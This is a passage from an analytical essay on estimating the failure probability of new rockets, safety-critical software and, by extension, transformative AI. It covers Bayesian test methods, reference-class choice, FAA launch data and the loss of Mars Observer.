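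Any design change weakens evidence from earlier tests. Under the Space Force standard, an engine normally stops counting towards the four if a problem in its tests leads to a redesign. Murphy and colleagues also report that in the F-1, J-2 and Shuttle engine programmes, the first 80 per cent of development tests typically exposed 90 per cent of the failures, so stopping there would have missed the rest.

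### Testing for hidden faults

Vesely and Colon (2010), in *Demonstrating the Safety and Reliability of a New System or Spacecraft*, argue that the zero-failure formula asks for far too many tests. In their model, a new design fails because it contains a fault. Random failures belong mainly to the later, mature phase of its life. Each clean test therefore raises the probability that the design has no failure-causing fault. If P(0) is that probability before testing, and p is the chance that one test would expose a fault if there were one, the probability after N clean tests is

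P(0 | N) = P(0) / [P(0) + (1 − P(0)) × (1 − p)^N]

A design with no fault passes every test, while a faulty one fails each test with probability p. If p is 0.25, a faulty design has a 5.6 per cent chance of passing ten tests. If P(0), the probability of no fault before testing, is 0.5, then ten passes raise the probability of no fault to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.056), or 95 per cent.

Reaching 99 per cent takes 16 tests without a failure, far fewer than the 69 that the zero-failure formula requires for a reliability of 0.99 at 50 per cent confidence. The number of tests depends on confidence in the design before testing. Starting from 90 per cent takes nine tests, and starting from 5 per cent takes 27. Vesely and Colon base this starting probability on design analyses, audits, proven parts and earlier tests, so the calculation quantifies NASA's trade between flights and scrutiny.

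The paper's comparison with the usual zero-failure formula is less favourable than it looks. For ten tests without a failure, the paper's method gives 95 per cent reliability, and the column labelled 50 per cent gives 87. That 87 per cent is the lower end of a two-sided interval, which corresponds to 75 per cent confidence in the formula. At 50 per cent confidence, the formula gives 93 per cent, close to the paper's 95.

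The two methods also measure different things, because a fault may exist without causing a failure on the next flight. In the example, there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would cause a failure on a quarter of flights like the tests, so the probability of failure on the next such flight is only about 1.3 per cent.

The weak point is p, the chance that a test exposes a fault if one exists, which the formula assumes is 25 per cent. If the fault would appear in only one test in a thousand, 16 clean tests would raise the probability that there is no fault from 50 per cent to just 50.4. The formula requires few tests because it assumes that rare faults don't exist, but these are usually the ones engineers find last.

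Vesely and Colon recommend using low values for both inputs to allow for uncertainty. In an example where both inputs were very uncertain, the average probability of having no fault was 80 per cent after five successful tests, but the 5th percentile was 40 per cent. After 20 successful tests, the average was 98 per cent and the 5th percentile was 89 per cent. This is a reasonable way to combine tests with other evidence, but it relies on the expert judgement that a fixed test rule was supposed to exclude.

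System tests cost more than subsystem tests. In one example, Vesely and Colon consider two subsystems that each have a 70 per cent chance of being faultless, which gives 49 per cent for the whole system. Three successful tests of each subsystem, at a total cost of 120 units, raise the system's figure to 90 per cent. Three successful system tests alone would raise it to 88 per cent and cost 300 units, so the cheaper subsystem tests should come first. Adding the three system tests after them raises the figure to 98.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that every fault lies inside a subsystem, so it leaves out interactions between subsystems, such as the foam strike that destroyed Columbia.

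### What a passed test leaves out

A certificate applies to the configuration that passed, which can reduce the number of flights that count toward it. Guarro (2014) gives the example of the Air Force's Titan IV in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*. The Titan IV flew 39 times and failed four times. Its later version, the Titan IVB, had different solid boosters and substantially different electronics. The main body of the Titan IVB never failed in 17 flights, but two of those missions failed because of their upper stages. A certifier could therefore count 17 straight successes for the main body, but not for a payload that needed an upper stage.

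Ground tests also leave out some flight conditions. Murphy and colleagues note that a test stand cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, and they recommend extra margin for conditions that tests cannot reproduce. This margin helps if the missing condition worsens a known stress, but is less useful if the condition causes a failure that engineers have not considered.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. A production mistake can affect a single vehicle, so successful flights by earlier vehicles are weak evidence about the next one. A faulty batch of parts or a change of supplier can affect several vehicles at once.

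Tests that repeat the same conditions provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Vesely and Colon replace N in their formula with the number of tests that don't overlap, and consider a case in which that number grows only with the logarithm of N. Twenty clean tests then count as about three. With the same starting probability of 50 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that each test detects a fault, they raise the probability that the design has no fault to 70 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for twenty independent tests.

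## The case that no useful figure exists before operation

When tests alone cannot show that a system meets a requirement, certifiers rely on audits and reviews for the rest of the evidence. Sceptics take this as an admission that nobody knows the figure. They argue that as requirements get stricter, more of the final figure comes from reviewers' judgement, which no one can check until the system has run for a long time.

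Much of this argument comes from researchers who assess safety-critical software. Software fails when its inputs trigger a mistake that has been there from the start, not because it wears out, so engineers can't protect it by adding strength, as they can with a strut. Safety requirements can also be very strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

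### Tests that would take a million years

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. If a flight computer may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion, its mean time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very uncertain estimate.

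Reliability growth models need less test time because they extrapolate from the failures that engineers have already fixed. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

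Developers can also ask separate teams to write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

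Testing cannot establish independence at these levels either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. In a hundred years of testing, there would be a 92 per cent chance of seeing no shared failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

The argument applies to failure rates below about one in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli accept that tests can measure higher rates. Even a very strict target may be testable if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can replay them quickly. A system that handles one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, would need 16 days of testing. So the difficulty depends on how the requirement compares with the number of realistic trials a developer can run. Rockets have much looser targets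 than airliners, but each trial requires a launch, and the 808 flights without a failure needed to show a risk of 1 in 270 at 95 per cent confidence are also out of reach.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can conclude from a test without any failures. Assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ. The chance of no failure in a test of length t₀ is then e^(−λt₀). To represent ignorance, they treat every value of λ from zero upward as equally likely. Multiplying this flat prior by the chance of the clean test, and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the distribution of λ after the test:

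t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

For any given λ, the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the distribution of λ gives

∫ (λ = 0 to ∞) e^(−λt) × t₀ × e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another million is only 0.1 per cent. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, a system must already have run for a billion without failing. This is the continuous version of Laplace's rule, under which a rocket with ten clean flights has an 11/21 chance of ten more clean flights.

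Littlewood and Strigini call the flat prior "rather unrealistic", since engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. They therefore looked for priors that would lead to a chosen conclusion, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours after running for 1,000 hours without failure. Before the test starts, one such prior already gives the system a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, and another gives 49.9 per cent. The test adds almost nothing, so the conclusion comes from whatever justified the prior.

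They then looked for evidence that could justify such a strong prior. If a development method has produced software of the required quality on all five earlier projects, Laplace's rule gives the next project a 6/7 chance, or 86 per cent, of doing the same. This is generous, because it assumes that the projects are alike and that someone has verified all five. Fixing faults also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In tests of one command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Combining several kinds of evidence makes the case stronger but, in their view, still much weaker than the requirements demand.

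Regulators have responded in different ways. The guidance for certifying airliner software prescribes good development practice instead of a failure probability, because its drafters concluded that available methods could not support one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a milder position in IEC 61508, an international safety standard whose drafters recommended statistical testing but accepted that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

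In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their message but rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. What an engineer can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, so the main doubt is often whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct.

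### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, extend this doubt to any calculation of a very small risk. They were writing about asteroid impacts and the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A calculated probability, they point out, holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

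P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the published figure, P(X | A), is one in a billion. This is the probability of catastrophe X if argument A is sound. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the published figure, and making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

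Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument is optimistic. A statistical study estimated that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of medical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Roughly 11 per cent of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These rates are loose guides to a risk assessment that several teams have checked, and many of the errors would not change a conclusion. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, because the analyst no longer has a model to use.

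When the published figure for a risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. This is Ord and colleagues' reply to the objection that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. They also accept that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, since both would have to fail.

The correction is much smaller for a moderate risk. Suppose a model puts a spacecraft's risk of losing its crew at 1 in 270, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model omits something that makes the true risk 1 in 50. The overall risk is about 1 in 188, which is less than double the model's figure. The same doubt would have raised the 1 in 100,000 that NASA management gave for the Shuttle, and that Feynman disputed, to about 1 in 500.

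### Guarantees and estimates

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) objects to statistics for a different reason. Yudkowsky uses space probes as a comparison when discussing the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Of Mars Observer, which NASA lost shortly before it was due to enter Mars orbit, he writes that "you can't get solid guarantees on space probes using mathematically valid statistics". Statistical guarantees require tests drawn from the same distribution of conditions as real use, and a probe's tests on Earth are not. He adds that aerospace engineers know this and have never suggested that a mathematical guarantee could apply.

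He is right about guarantees, because the zero-failure formula and Littlewood and Strigini's calculation give a confidence level only if the trials represent later use. Engineers often admit such limits, as Cross and Vesely did about their bounds and Murphy and colleagues did about engine tests.

His claim that engineers have never tried is too sweeping. The Saturn V's engines originally had a formal reliability target to meet.

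Engineers also routinely estimate probabilities before first flights. The FAA requires a failure probability for new launchers, and NASA estimated the risk to Crew Dragon's astronauts before any of them flew. Agencies use such figures to decide whether to fly and where to spend money on safety, and they know that the figures can be badly wrong, as the Shuttle's early ones were. Launchers and capsules are easier cases than probes, because the same design flies repeatedly and builds up a record. But Yudkowsky makes rough estimates for probes too. He thinks a team that relied on software updates to fix its mistakes would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and he notes that well-run probes succeed more often than not.

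Analysts can include doubt about test conditions in an estimate by using a cautious method that Littlewood and Strigini describe, which assumes that the system fails whenever a key assumption is false. If tests support a failure probability of 1 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they left out something important about real use, the overall failure probability is at most about 6 per cent. This bound is still an estimate because it depends on the judgement behind the 5 per cent.

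### Why people estimate anyway

A regulator who refuses to put a number on a launch still has to allow or forbid it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger launch decision with decisions about AI, makes this point about risk management in general. Engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on before Challenger, and experts' probability estimates are often imprecise and disputed. The paper concludes that people have to work with these estimates whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options.

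The need for a number doesn't make the number accurate, and a regulator with little confidence in any estimate can still refuse permission. But Littlewood and Strigini see probability as a way to express that lack of confidence. Their 2011 article discusses practitioners who reject such figures as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-deception, and who want better engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that calling one practice better than another is a claim about how often accidents will happen.

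Estimates may also help engineers find ways to reduce risk. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers need figures for software to show that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He thinks this is possible for some software but probably not for all. He also thinks that developers who only follow a standard may miss improvements that a calculation would have revealed.

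Estimates that are wrong in absolute terms can still rank designs correctly. If a model puts the failure risks of two designs at 1 in 200 and 1 in 400 but misses four-fifths of the risk in each, the true figures are 1 in 40 and 1 in 80, and the second design is still safer. The ranking can fail if the model misses more in one design than in the other, as it would have for the Delta and Soyuz families. If the model were right about the first design but ten times too low for the second, the true risks would be 1 in 200 and 1 in 40, and the ranking would reverse.

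### A bound from one stated belief

Much of the sceptical case concerns the prior, which an assessor has to specify in full and can rarely defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that gives the worst result among those consistent with these beliefs.

The method grew out of cases like Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. Its designers had set a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands for the software that shuts the reactor down, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review then showed that the plant would still be safe enough at one in 1,000, partly because it had a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted this before the reactor operated. Some of the reasoning, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims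 about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), was that people who were fairly confident of the stricter figure could treat the looser one as certain. The paper investigates when that is valid.

Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands (0.0005), and gives no other information about the failure rate. The worst prior consistent with this puts 99 per cent of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1 per cent at certain failure. The chance that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.010495, almost all of which comes from the expert's 1 per cent doubt.

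If the system then handles 50 test demands without failing, certain failure is ruled out, so the worst prior puts the doubt at a lower failure rate. A very high rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a very low one would do little harm. The most damaging rate is therefore about 1 failure in 50 demands.

| Possible failure rate | Belief before the tests | Chance of 50 clean tests | Belief after the tests |
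|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 99% | 97.5% | 99.63% |
| 0.0202 | 1% | 36% | 0.37% |

Multiplying each rate by the belief in it after the tests and adding the products gives 0.000573. Fifty tests without a failure therefore reduce the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand from about 1 in 95 to about 1 in 1,750, whatever else the expert believes.

The result still depends mostly on the expert's judgement. Without any prior, 50 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the expert had been 90 per cent confident instead of 99, the bound after the tests would have been about 0.0013. The method makes that dependence explicit, but someone still has to justify the 99 per cent.

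The bound also never falls below 0.0005, however many tests succeed, because the worst-case prior puts no belief at any lower rate. Bishop and colleagues show that it can fall further if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults, which is the idea behind Vesely and Colon's test plans. If that probability is 50 per cent, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to about 27 in a million. Bishop and colleagues' own formula gives about 3 in a million, which is too low because it leaves 49 per cent of the belief at a failure rate of 0.0005. After that many clean tests, moving this 49 per cent to a rate near 0.00013 gives a worse result and fits the expert's stated beliefs equally well. Bishop and colleagues think experts can defend a belief in a faultless system more easily than a claim about tiny failure rates, because a simple design and a formal check of its correctness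 are evidence that the system has no faults.

Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have extended the method to other claims and kinds of evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for surviving any number of future demands, and stress that the method is conservative only for a particular claim, model and set of beliefs. In the example above, the worst case places the 1 per cent of doubt at a failure rate of 1 in 50 when the claim is about the next demand, but at about 1 in 280 when it is about surviving the next 1,000.

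The results also assume that trials are independent and represent real use, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the other evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated. An unbroken run of successes can then eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence, because the tests may be repeating conditions that a poor system can survive.

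## Which earlier systems are similar enough to count

All the methods described so far use past cases. Launch regulators use them to get an overall failure rate, risk assessors to get failure rates for parts, growth modellers to set a starting point and a slope, and sceptics to set a prior. Statisticians call the cases used to calculate a rate its reference class. The rate's accuracy depends on which cases are chosen, and no formula determines which to choose. People who agree on the arithmetic can still estimate a new rocket's chance of failure at 10 per cent or 70 per cent because they chose different cases.

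### Counting early failures

Guikema and Paté-Cornell published a count of early launch failures in 2005, in *Probability of Infancy Problems for Space Launch Vehicles*. It covers the first five launches of new vehicles between 1960 and 2000. Vesely and Colon reproduce the figures:

| Launch number | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | 95% Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 13 | 32% | 20–47% |
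| 2 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 14–40% |
| 3 | 38 | 6 | 16% | 8–31% |
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 17% | 8–32% |
| 5 | 34 | 7 | 21% | 10–37% |

The rate falls only until the third launch, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain part of the pattern. Seven of the 41 vehicles had no fifth launch in the period, so the later rows probably leave out some poor designs that their developers abandoned.

Cross and Vesely counted 15 failures in 151 flights, a rate of 10 per cent, which is less than a third of the rate for first launches in this table. Their rate is lower partly because they included only American developers that already had at least five successful launches. Their list omits Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, and the original version of Falcon 9.

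The other reason is that they counted a vehicle as new if it had a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of strap-on boosters, so nine versions of Atlas V and nine of Delta IV each count as new. Suppose ten rocket families each have a 30 per cent chance of failing on their first flight, and each later produces eight versions whose first flights fail 5 per cent of the time. Counting only families gives an expected 3 failures in 10 first flights. Counting versions as well gives 7 in 90, or about 8 per cent. The lower rate is a fair guide for an Atlas V with one more booster, but a poor one for a rocket designed from scratch.

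### Leaving out the early Space Age

The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) starts its count of launches in 1980, as the FAA and the Air Force did. It argues for ignoring the earliest launches because almost nobody knew how to build a working space rocket in the 1950s, and engineers have learned a good deal since.

If this is right, dropping the early flights should lower the failure rate. But the article reports 14 mission failures in 29 first flights between January 1980 and March 2002, or 48 per cent, against Guikema and Paté-Cornell's 32 per cent for a period that began in 1960. Comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of the early flights, because the counts differ in more than their dates. The article treats a vehicle as new only if it isn't a direct derivative of an existing one. It also counts a working payload left in a poor orbit as a failure. This second choice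 makes a large difference, because about 6 per cent of all launches since 1980 were mission failures but only about 3 per cent failed to reach any orbit.

A later starting date also leaves less data. With 14 failures in 29 flights and a uniform prior, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of failure is about 31 to 66 per cent.

The article gives first-flight failure rates of 33 per cent for experienced companies and 73 per cent for novices. These rates match 6 failures in 18 flights and 8 in 11. The FAA's 2005 guide lists 5 in 18 and 8 in 11 for the same years, so the two counts probably cover the same 29 flights but differ on the outcome of one. The article's second-flight failure rates are 38 per cent for experienced companies and 57 per cent for novices. It concludes that a novice is nearly certain to have a failure in its first two launches, but its rates give a probability of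 88 per cent if the two flights are independent.

A count can also include too many late flights. Norris, Bettinger and Grile (2025), in *Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers*, counted 51 failures in 538 launches by France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea, from each country's first launch to the end of 2023. The failure rate of 9.5 per cent is close to Cross and Vesely's rate for early flights, but it mixes maiden flights with routine launches of mature rockets. The combined success rate is above 90 per cent, but only six of the 18 rocket families did that well, presumably because the reliable ones flew most often.

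### New rockets in 2025 and 2026

From January 2025 to late November 2026, 24 orbital rockets or new versions of them flew for the first time, and seven (29 per cent) failed. The first flight of Starship's Version 3, a partial success, counts as a success here. What happened to a booster after it finished its part of the launch does not affect the count.

Half of the 24 were variants of a complete rocket that had already flown, meaning the same rocket with different boosters, an upgraded stage or a letter added to its name. Of the 12 that remain, five failed:

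- **Failed:** Spectrum, Eris and HANBIT-Nano in 2025; Ceres-2 and Tianlong-3 in 2026
- **Succeeded:** New Glenn and Zhuque-3 in 2025; Kinetica 2, Soyuz-5, Long March 10B, Vikram-1 and Pallas-1 in 2026

The failure rate for these 12 is 42 per cent. The naming rule excludes China's Long March 12A and 12B as variants, although both have first stages built for recovery and are arguably new rockets. Including them lowers the rate to 5 in 14, or 36 per cent.

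Reusable boosters also make it harder to decide which flights failed. In its draft circular, the FAA counts a failure whenever a vehicle does not complete a planned phase of flight, and it lists a booster's landing burn among the typical events of a flight. New Glenn and Zhuque-3 reached orbit on their first flights, but neither booster landed safely. If these two flights count as failures, at least 7 of the 12 flights failed, or 58 per cent.

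Five of the 12 rockets came from companies that had never reached orbit before. Three of those five failed, compared with two of the other seven. Experience seems to help, as it does in the older counts, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

The table sets these counts beside the older ones.

| Flights counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First two flights, highest-risk group of new operators | 10 in 14 | 71% |
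| First flights of new vehicles, 1980–2002 | 14 in 29 | 48% |
| First flights of new rockets, 2025–26 | 5 in 12 | 42% |
| First flights of new vehicles, 1960–2000 | 13 in 41 | 32% |
| First flights of new rockets and variants, 2025–26 | 7 in 24 | 29% |
| First two flights of new vehicles by new operators | 19 in 67 | 28% |
| First two flights of new models and variants, experienced American developers | 15 in 151 | 10% |
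| All launches by five countries, to 2023 | 51 in 538 | 9% |

### Splitting the new operators

The top row comes from the draft circular, where the FAA divides new operators' 67 flights into three groups based on whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine.

| Group | Failures | Rate | Beta distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 in 14 | 71% | Beta(10.5, 4.5) | 70% |
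| Medium | 4 in 27 | 15% | Beta(4.5, 23.5) | 16% |
| Low | 5 in 26 | 19% | Beta(5.5, 21.5) | 20% |

In the FAA's overlap test, the high group's distribution barely overlaps the others, and the chance that its true failure rate is below either of theirs is less than 1 per cent. The other two overlap too heavily to count as separate groups. The "low" group failed slightly more often than the "medium" group, and its true failure rate has roughly a two in three chance of being higher. The FAA judges the overlap by eye in this example, but advises operators to set a numerical threshold.

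A test like this can mislead if the analyst has already searched the data for a good split, because any list of failures contains patterns that arose by chance. If an analyst tries 20 criteria that have nothing to do with reliability, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The FAA therefore also requires a logical reason for each criterion, and gives separating every fourth flight from the rest as an example of a split without one. This requirement rules out the most arbitrary splits, but people are good at thinking of reasons for a pattern they have already seen.

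If every flight were independent, a search through possible criteria would be unlikely to produce the high group by chance. Fourteen flights picked at random from the 67 would include ten or more failures only about once in 5,000 tries. But the data include up to two flights of each vehicle, and a fault that destroys the first may also destroy the second. If both flights always had the same result, there would be about half as many independent trials, and a split this sharp would turn up about once in 100 tries. A search through a few dozen criteria would then have a fair chance of finding one.

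Even when a difference between groups is real, the group that looks worst has probably had some bad luck too, so the next operator of this kind may face a risk somewhat below 71 per cent. Narrow groups also have little data, so the 90 per cent interval for the high group runs from about 50 to 87 per cent, compared with about 20 to 38 per cent for all 67 flights.

### Candidate classes for advanced AI

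Analysts of rocket failures at least agree that the cases should be rockets. There is no such agreement about a transformative AI system, meaning one able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The case to be judged is its first deployment, its first use in conditions where a serious failure might not be reversible. People have compared it with several kinds of past case, or rely on a comparison without stating it:

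- **New rockets and spacecraft.** Yudkowsky compares artificial superintelligence with space probes, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares decisions about AI with the Challenger launch. The closest launch record would be that of new rockets by new developers.
- **Software releases.** Littlewood and Strigini's example of five earlier projects built by the same method is a class of this kind, although they were writing about safety-critical software in general.
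- **Earlier AI models.** AI developers rely on this class when they expect safety methods that worked on one generation of models to work on the next.
- **New technologies in general.** Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), uses the steam engine as a comparison. It stands for the easy case, in which developers need only train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. He does not expect them to fail in that case.

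Under the FAA's draft circular, similarity depends on the vehicle's characteristics, the developer's approach to reliability and the organisation. The circular allows data from a similar subsystem on a different type of vehicle, but most of the vehicle characteristics it lists, including propellants, boosters and heat shielding, have no counterpart in an AI system. It is stricter about the developer's experience, an organisational criterion, which should count only if it involved vehicles of similar scale and technology. Experience with launch vehicles therefore does not carry over to re-entry vehicles. Neither rule would justify using a rocket's failure rate for an AI system. The other organisational criteria are easier to apply to AI. The FAA suggests asking whether a rocket company's safety staff are independent, how often people leave and who audits the work, and an outsider could ask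 an AI company the same questions. The answers might show which AI developers are riskier than others, but they would not give a failure rate.

Ordinary software runs on the same kind of computer as AI, and the same companies often make both. Many of these companies also fix faults after release, much like rocket developers who expect early failures. But programmers write ordinary software line by line and can inspect its logic, while a large AI model acquires its behaviour in training. Most software releases are also updates to programs already in use. Like a rocket count full of variants, a failure rate based on these releases would probably make a first deployment look much too safe.

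Earlier AI models match best on all three criteria, since the same people may train and test successive models by similar methods. But the step from one model to the next may be large. The FAA gives earlier flights less weight, or none, after a significant upgrade, such as a design change that greatly improves performance. It treats Falcon 1 and the first two versions of Falcon 9 as separated by such upgrades. An AI system could become transformative through a similar improvement. However, the FAA gives full weight to flights before minor changes and, in most cases, before repairs. If AI systems become transformative through many small steps, each model may be a good guide to the next. Much of the disagreement over using earlier models is therefore about how large the steps will be.

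New technologies in general share no design, approach to reliability or organisation, so they meet none of the criteria. They are also hard to score. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 but never solved its problems, and later inventors made steam power practical. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769 that had no brakes and reportedly hit a wall. Steam power is a success if we score the eventual result, but not if we score the first machines. People also remember the technologies that worked, so a list made from memory will contain too many successes.

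An analyst can use more than one class of earlier systems. The FAA allows different similar vehicles for different phases of a flight, and an AI analyst could use software releases to estimate ordinary faults and earlier models to estimate misbehaviour that developers have seen before. Neither class would cover the kinds of failure that no earlier system has had, which matter most in a first deployment.

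### Classes that predict their own members

When analysts disagree about which earlier systems are similar enough, they can test a proposed class by checking how well its members' outcomes predict one another. They hide one member's outcome, forecast it from the others, and repeat this for every member. A common score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

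Applied to the FAA's 67 flights, this test agrees with the overlap test:

| How the flights are grouped | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One class | 0.209 |
| High group separate, other two combined | 0.165 |
| Three separate groups | 0.169 |

Separating the high group improves the forecasts, but dividing the rest makes them slightly worse. If the FAA chose the groups after seeing these flights, the test overstates the benefit of the split, and later flights are a fairer check. The 12 new rockets of 2025 and 2026 allow such a check of the FAA's older distinction between new and experienced developers. If any earlier success in reaching orbit counts as experience, the 2005 guide's raw rates of 73 and 28 per cent score 0.226 on these rockets, slightly better than the 0.244 for a single rate of 45 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent for all 12 scores 0.34, though Cross and Vesely intended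 that rate only for experienced American developers. Twelve flights are too few to settle whether the distinction improves forecasts.

The test is much less informative for AI because no earlier AI model has caused an irreversible failure on the scale that people fear from a transformative one. If we had forecast no such failure for each model from the record of the others, we would have been right every time so far, but we would learn little from that about whether the method could predict the first such failure.

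Developers could still test how well earlier models predict lesser failures. Before each release, a company could list the faults it expects in the new model, based on the previous generation, and compare the list with what users find. If these forecasts held up over several generations, including some with large jumps in ability, earlier models would deserve more weight as a reference class. If the forecasts were good after small steps and poor after large ones, the FAA's rule about significant upgrades would apply to AI as well, and the record of earlier models would be weak evidence about a transformative one.

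## Whether tests before first use reproduce the conditions of use

Analysts also rely on tests of the new system itself. Every method that counts these tests as evidence assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in testing. People disagree about how often this is true for spacecraft, and disagree more about whether it will be true for advanced AI.

### The loss of Mars Observer

Mars Observer left Earth in September 1992. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, the spacecraft began a programmed sequence to pressurise its propellant tanks. It first switched off its transmitter to protect the transmitter tubes from shock, according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*. The signal should have returned 14 minutes later, but controllers never heard from the spacecraft again.

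Mars Observer's engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. One helium tank pressurised both, so pipes connected the two sides, and check valves, which let gas through in only one direction, were supposed to keep the oxidiser out of the shared pipes. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) considers about 60 ways the spacecraft could have failed. In the one it rates most probable, a little oxidiser seeped back through the check valves during the 11-month cruise and condensed in the cold pipes. When the helium rushed in, it would have pushed the oxidiser into the fuel line, where the two could have ignited and burst the pipe. The escaping gas could then have spun the spacecraft too fast for it to communicate.

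The investigators could not prove this because they had no data from the failure itself. They also considered three other causes possible: a pressure regulator that failed open, a valve's explosive initiator that shot out and hit something, and a short circuit in the power supply.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky says that both fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked, and that the explosion happened when the engine restarted. The investigators, however, thought that very little fuel would have leaked, and that the pipe burst when the tanks were pressurised, 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on these details. He argues that tests in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity, so the mission remained the first of its kind however carefully NASA prepared.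 For this reason he denies that statistics can guarantee a probe's success.

The investigation supports this only in part, because nobody had tested the valves for this mission. Engineers accepted them "through qualification by similarity", since valves of the same design had worked on satellites in Earth orbit, where the pipes are warmer. The tanks were originally to be pressurised five days after launch. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, managers decided in February 1992 to wait until the spacecraft approached Mars, because early pressurisation had caused problems on other missions. Valves intended to work for five days near Earth therefore had to hold back the oxidiser for 11 months in much colder conditions.

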